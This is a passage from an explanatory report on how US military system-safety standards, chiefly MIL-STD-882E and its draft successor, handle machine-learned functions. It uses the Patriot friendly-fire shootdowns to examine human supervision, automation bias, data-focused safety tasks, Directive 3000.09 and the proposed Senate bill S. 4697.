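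| Procedures for aircraft without working IFF | The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault |
| Information from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | The crew had training in reacting quickly and trusting the system |

These safeguards were less independent than they appear. The board thought the missing communications equipment might have contributed to both the missing codes and the crew's poor picture of the airspace. The cockpit gave no warning of some power failures, so one fault could disable both the encrypted IFF and the procedures for coping without it.

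According to Hawley, the Army then added another safeguard by having Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Radar interference later created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, counted three deaths in the two shootdowns.

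The standby setting was an interlock, but making the launchers ready also removed the last barrier to firing. A safer design would have required separate commands for the two actions. Engineers could have found this problem by examining what the "ready" command did in each mode.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against enemy missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18% of engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber targets, a low error rate per sortie can still mean that a large share of shots are at friendly aircraft.

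### Time is not enough

The Tornado case is a useful test of whether a person with little time to decide can count as a safeguard. The board found that the crew had about one minute. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had time to stop the engagement but little reason to think they should. Their radar showed an incoming missile, IFF received no reply, and they had no direct link to headquarters. Category 2 requires detection as well as time, so having a minute to intervene should not be enough to qualify when the crew lacks the information to recognize a mistake.

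ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defensive systems. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and extra time helps less after about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task was quite different from identifying aircraft.

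ARI also says the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. The board's figure of about one minute is more reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. A five-second minimum would not have prevented that shootdown. ARI regards time as necessary but not sufficient, and calls for training and displays that explain the machine's recommendations.

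### Automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to miss its errors or follow its advice without checking. ARI cites research, including a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings, finding that people under time pressure are less likely to check a machine's recommendation. This matters for safeguards because a program is most likely to need a machine's help when people have the least time.

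The bias may be particularly hard to overcome when a model is usually right. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, an operator will on average approve hundreds of correct ones before seeing a wrong one. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that the Patriot operator's work was almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

Training had made the problem worse. An Army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but Hawley found that this information had not reached operator training.

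The inquiries did not settle how far better supervision could help. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley also recommended these changes after the war, but by 2017 he had concluded that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Human approval can also make a system useless if it takes too long to get. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argued that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

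A program can test whether its operators are an effective safeguard by inserting false recommendations into ordinary exercises and counting how many the operators reject. Even if they rejected all of 30 independent false recommendations, the 3/n rule would only show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below one in ten. The tests would have to use realistic workloads and come without warning, since an operator who expects a trick will be more careful than usual.

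### Supervision on paper

MIL-STD-882E gives programs a reason to exaggerate their safeguards, because they can avoid code analysis by placing the software in a category with less control. If the worst mishap is Critical, claiming that an operator can intervene is enough to avoid the analysis.

Before the Tornado shootdown, a program could have listed five safeguards for Patriot's engagement function and claimed category 3. The claim would have seemed reasonable on paper, but none of the five worked when the Tornado was shot down. After the accident, investigators could read the classification rules and see that they were too broad, whereas a trained model would have had no such rules for them to read.

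Hawley saw a similar problem with the Department of Defense's requirement for "positive human control" of automated air defences, which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Nagy and Miller likewise called a user's final approval "meaningless" if the user does not know how well the algorithm handles real conditions.

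A review board could reduce the incentive by treating the claimed category as provisional until the program has tested the safeguards together. For the delivery robot, testers could send lookalikes with invalid tags, break the radio link and ask operators to approve wrong deliveries. If the operators usually approved them, the board could refuse to count human approval as a safeguard. Only the lock would then protect against a lookalike, and the network's index would return to 1.

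## Rules being written for machine-learned functions

Some trained models will keep a software criticality index of 1 because nothing independent can check them in time. The Navy, the Army and the group that maintains MIL-STD-882E have been working on tasks that a developer could complete for such models, mostly about training data. Green (2023) pointed out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the standard offers no guidance on AI.

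### Corrupted inputs and training data

Three of Nagy and Sivapragasam's six recommendations concern whether a function needs machine learning and autonomy. The other three apply later, when engineers examine how one part of the system could contribute to a hazard. They keep their usual hazard table and add a column that groups the tasks by subject, such as corrupted inputs or training data.

For corrupted inputs, the developers answer six questions, which amount to the following:

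1. Could a corrupted message, database query or software interface change the model's inputs enough to require more training?
2. If so, does the training data need a more complex make-up, such as backup sources for some of the inputs?
3. Will the developers take these variations into account when they choose an algorithm?
4. Will they need many more examples?
5. Can they find or create enough examples of the corruption?
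6. Is there good reason to think those examples resemble real corruption?

Nagy and Sivapragasam apply the questions to the delivery robots' mission planner, which sorts situations into five classes using 17 attributes. They trained some of the candidate algorithms on 15,000 examples.

Suppose a faulty radio link can delete any one of the 17 attributes, and the developers want 100 examples of each missing attribute in each of the 5 classes. They need 17 × 5 × 100 = 8,500 examples, more than half the size of the existing set. If the link can delete two attributes at once, covering the 136 possible pairs takes 68,000 examples.

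They would probably have to simulate that many, which makes the sixth question the hardest. For example, a simulator might delete attributes at random while the real link always loses the end of a message, so the model would have trained on gaps unlike the real ones.

The questions about training data start with its source. Developers may take all the attributes from one source, combine sources that each supply some of them, or mix the two approaches. In every case the training inputs should match what the model will receive in the field. They don't match if, for example, a simulator supplies weather and traffic for the same moment but the fielded planner receives weather reports that are an hour old.

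Nagy and Sivapragasam also suggest counting the possible mission configurations and how many of them the training data covers. If there are 1,200 combinations of weather, terrain and time of day, and the data covers 300, a reviewer can see that three quarters are missing. They recommend comparing algorithms by cross-validation, where developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest.

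A reviewer can check these counts and comparisons. Most of the six questions about corruption require only an explanation, with no result that would count as failing. A developer could learn a lot by answering them carefully, but could also answer them all quickly and with little thought.

### The Navy's 14 tasks

Nagy later wrote a fuller list, *Level of Rigor Tasks for AI Development*, for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the safety of Navy weapons. The list is dated March 2022, four years after the latest revision of the Joint Services guide. According to Green, it contains 14 tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The tasks that apply depend on how much confidence a program needs in the function.

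The stages closely follow the standard's list (requirements, architecture, design, code and testing). Nagy's list therefore offers an answer to what design and code analysis should mean for a neural network, a question the Navy left open in 2021. Each task consists of questions or considerations that developers use to evaluate the function. How much they learn from the tasks depends on whether the answers must include measurements.

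Green also listed new kinds of analysis that treat the data set as a possible source of hazards. One is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way something could go wrong, what would happen and how to prevent it. For the weapon that flew into the ground because someone confused feet with metres, one line might be:

| Failure in the data | Effect | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
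| Someone labels a height in the wrong unit | The weapon flies too low | Compare every label with a terrain map |

Engineers can do this before training starts, when a wrong label is still easy to correct. Green wanted safety engineers involved that early, but warned that the system safety workforce lacks understanding of machine learning.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) has to certify that equipment is safe before soldiers use it. Mutuel's 2024 briefing from the command's safety office, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, judged that the current safety requirements probably do not suit systems with AI.

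Mutuel identified seven concerns that arise over the life of a model. The right-hand column gives examples of evidence that would address them. These examples are inferences and are not from the briefing.

| Concern | Evidence a developer could produce |
|---|---|
| Which data matter for safety, and what hazards they create | A hazard analysis of the data set |
| Whether training covers safety | A minimum number of examples of each dangerous situation |
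| Limits on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller | Test results before and after pruning, for each condition |
| Independence of training and testing | Records showing that no scene appears in both |
| Completeness of validation | A list of conditions, with the number of trials in each |
| Operating conditions | A mechanism that disengages the model outside them |
| Monitoring in service | Incident reports that lead to a new risk assessment |

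Pruning shows why an overall accuracy figure is not enough. Suppose 1% of the test images show a person lying down, and pruning cuts the detection rate for those images from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which a developer might accept in exchange for a faster network.

The briefing also sorts AI into six levels, from tools that assist a person to systems whose decisions nobody can override. AMCOM expected to certify every level except the last. These levels are a poor substitute for the software control categories. An alarm that a driver relies on counts as assistance but can be in category 2. A system that makes its own decisions but lets an operator override them can also be in category 2, or in category 1 if the operator has too little time to intervene.

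AMCOM began updating its software safety regulation, 385-17, to cover AI. The processes under revision include the criteria for control authority and how engineers determine the level of rigor. Mutuel did not propose new control categories, a new matrix or a new list of tasks for each index, so the briefing is more a plan for an adapted method than the method itself.

The most developed part is a technique called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

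1. Identify the losses that matter to the people involved, and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

A control action can be unsafe if it is not given, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

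STPA can find accidents in which no component fails. In the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, the Patriot launcher worked as its designers intended when an officer gave the "ready" command.

According to Mutuel, STPA generated test cases and revealed missing interfaces in the Army's future vertical lift program, which is developing new aircraft. She concluded that such methods offer a way forward but not a complete solution. For a trained model, STPA can show that a certain command would be dangerous and that no safeguard would stop it, but not how often the model will issue that command.

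### MIL-STD-882F

The Air Force drafted a successor to 882E in January 2021. The draft's cover letter, which Green quotes, called the standard's guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and explained that software hazard analysis had assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

Non-determinism is only part of the difficulty. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The greater difficulty is that nobody can predict that answer by inspecting its weights. A rule that applied only to non-deterministic software could therefore miss most of the image networks that cause the problem.

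The draft included an AI criticality index with its own matrix, both unfinished. A separate index may be unnecessary, because engineers can already grade a machine-learned function with the existing matrix, and the gap is in the tasks each grade requires.

A month after the Air Force finished its draft, the Department of Defense decided to set up the joint working group, which had to consider outside standards before revising its own. Hales reported that the group began to analyse gaps in 882E on 31 May 2023 and expected the work to take two or three months. In October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega, its members were still meeting to review the 62 gaps. The group had still not sent standards bodies the request for information it had drafted by June 2023.

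DeLuca and Vega described a revision in stages. If the working group recommends it and the department's standardization council approves, the Air Force will publish 882F and then decide what belongs in 882G. Material on AI could therefore be delayed until 882G.

Officials considered covering AI in MIL-STD-882F, the revision of 882E. Green reported in 2023 that the revision might include tasks for AI at each level of rigor, a more detailed functional hazard analysis and a plan for managing safety data. Mutuel also listed AI among the revision's subjects.

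MIL-STD-882F seems not to have been published as of early October 2026, and AEDC still based its safety rules on 882E that May. For now, a program office that wants data tasks must write them into the contract. Otherwise, a contractor can meet the standard's wording without examining the training data.

### Guidance on testing and on code written by AI

On 27 February 2025, the department issued a guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, so they can use the results to correct it.

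A program that followed excellent testing advice would still need the separate code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for an index 1 function.

A newer instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers a different problem, developers' use of AI to write code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. Projects must also keep a record of the models and important datasets they used to generate or test software.

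If an AI tool writes the code for the truck's brake controller, reviewers can read it and compare it with the requirements, as they would with a programmer's work. They have no such code to read for a network trained to recognise people, so compliance with this instruction is not evidence that anyone has analysed a trained model.

### Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) goes further than these guides because it is Department of Defense policy and applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the text that Scharre reproduces, designers must include appropriate system safety measures that follow MIL-STD-882E. They must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. Scharre noted that this last requirement was new in 2023 and is often hard to meet with deep neural networks.

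The word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for judgement, as does the condition that the measures should suit the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A developer can make data sources auditable by recording where each image came from and who labelled it. Explaining why a network selected a particular target is much harder, and the quoted policy does not specify how good the explanation must be.

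The directive also requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" this, which Scharre considered stricter. The newer wording is more realistic, since no practical number of trials can guarantee how a network will behave, but it is useful only if someone decides how much confidence is sufficient.

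The office of the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, and on new methods of verification. It must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI parts, it works with the department's chief AI officer on testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability.

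Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms take it outside the earlier approval. It is unclear how this applies to retraining, which can change what the weapon does without changing the program, as in the launcher example.

Some weapons do not need this senior review, including those that defend a base or a crewed platform against urgent or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. These weapons may target objects such as aircraft and missiles, but not people. Patriot in automatic mode could qualify when it defends a base. The requirement to follow MIL-STD-882E still applies to these weapons, and the standard's tasks are more important for them because they skip the senior review.

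On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, but no reissued directive seems to have become public by early October.

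US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary on 12 June to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The pressure for speed has since grown. On 30 September the secretary created Project Agincourt, which will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Army guidance issued the next day calls for autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028.

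A revised directive could drop the reference to MIL-STD-882E or the rule on auditable technology. A program whose contract cites the standard would still have to follow it. But the current directive applies the standard to weapons as a matter of policy, even if a program office leaves it out of a contract.

### Senate bill S. 4697

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would put much of the directive into law, so the department could not remove those requirements by reissuing its policy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

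The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or attack targets. These are its main differences from the 2023 directive on the kind of evidence a developer or the department would need:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the system | Relevant staff can audit and explain it, as appropriate | Relevant staff with clearance can audit and explain it as far as possible |
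| System safety | Follows MIL-STD-882E | Follows military standards for system safety, with no edition named |
| Defensive weapons under supervision | No senior review | Senior review if the area is densely populated or contains essential civilian infrastructure |
| Records | Documentation of data sources and design | Also target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions for each system |

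The bill does not name an edition of MIL-STD-882, so it would not need an amendment when 882F replaces 882E. It does not mention code analysis or set a maximum failure rate, so the gap in the index 1 tasks would have to be addressed in the standard.

The rule on records could still help investigators. For a neural network, a record of "decision logic" would have to include at least the weights in use and the sensor data it received. Investigators could then rerun the network and reproduce its mistake, even if they could not explain it. They could also change that data to see what would have produced a different answer.

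The bill also requires tests with realistic civilian activity, tests of any later changes, and a central collection of reports on failures and unintended behaviour. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a similar plan that the House has considered in the draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The plan would report, track and correct AI incidents across the department, although many of its details were vague. Incident reports would show how models fail in real use, but only after a system is in the field.

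### Civil aviation and road vehicles

Civil regulators face the same difficulty. In 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The draft is numbered ARP6983/ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

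Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate. They then show that the data covers those conditions, check the trained model, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. The last check could reveal errors from pruning or rounding. AMCOM's six levels of AI closely resemble EASA's, so the Army appears to have borrowed from civil practice already.

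Car makers have ISO 26262 and, since December 2024, a separate specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* proposes using ISO 26262 to supply details that MIL-STD-882E lacks. This could help with ordinary software but would do less for a trained model, since many of ISO 26262's techniques do not apply to machine learning.

### Whether new tasks would close the gap

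The military proposals differ in their standing and in what a developer would have to produce:

| Proposal | Standing | What a developer would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nagy and Sivapragasam's questions | Recommendations | Written answers about corrupted inputs and training data |
| The Navy's 14 tasks | Guidelines written for the Navy | Answers at five stages, including testing |
| AMCOM's adapted method | Under development in 2024 | Analyses of data and control actions, and possibly reports from the field |
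| Directive 3000.09 | In force, revision ordered | Test results, auditable data sources and clear controls for operators |
| S. 4697 | Bill in committee | Similar evidence, plus records of targeting decisions and tests after changes |

The case for data tasks is that they direct the work to where the faults are. Training data largely determines a model's behaviour, so a wrong label can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, and reviewers can find it by inspecting the data. Such tasks also suit the existing approach of MIL-STD-882E, which requires engineers to complete a set of tasks on the assumption that these make software safer. The standard has never required a measured failure rate for ordinary software. Inspecting data is imperfect, but so is inspecting code, where reviewers miss many defects.

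The objection is that training data is only one of the things that go into the product, whereas ordinary code is the product itself. Suppose the developers of the launcher network train it on all four combinations of selected tubes, each correctly labeled. An audit of the data would find nothing wrong, but if training stopped too soon and left the last weight at 1 instead of 2, the network would still allow firing with both tubes selected. Testing that combination once would reveal the fault, but further work on the data would not.

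This objection is strongest when documents take the place of tests. A developer can describe the sources of a data set, explain how the team chose the algorithm and express confidence in the simulator without showing that the model works. Nagy and Sivapragasam's list of stakeholders includes a program manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the safety risk, and such a manager has little reason to reject a well-written answer.

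New tasks could make the recorded risk less accurate. If 882F replaced code analysis with a set of questions about data, a program could avoid the automatic High rating for an index 1 model by answering them. The senior official who would otherwise have to accept the risk might never hear about it, although engineers would know little more about how the model behaves.

Statistical testing and data tasks work best together, because the tests need representative trials and the data tasks can identify the conditions those trials should cover. For the truck's pedestrian detector, a useful rule might require the developer to list the operating conditions, show how many training examples cover each one, and pass a set number of independent trials in each. The program would keep its High rating if the model failed the trials or the developer had no data for an important condition such as fog.

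The thresholds would be hard to choose, and the trials would be expensive. A program that retrains its model every month probably could not repeat all the trials each time. The department could allow fewer trials for small updates, but it would need evidence that small updates rarely cause large changes in behaviour.

An experiment could measure how much the data tasks alone contribute. Several teams would build a model for the same job on the same budget, but only some would do the tasks. Independent testers would compare the models in conditions that none of the teams had seen. If the models from the teams that did the tasks failed much less often, the department would have a good reason to give credit for the tasks. Nagy and Sivapragasam used a fictional system to find sensible questions, but it could not show that answering them makes a model safer.
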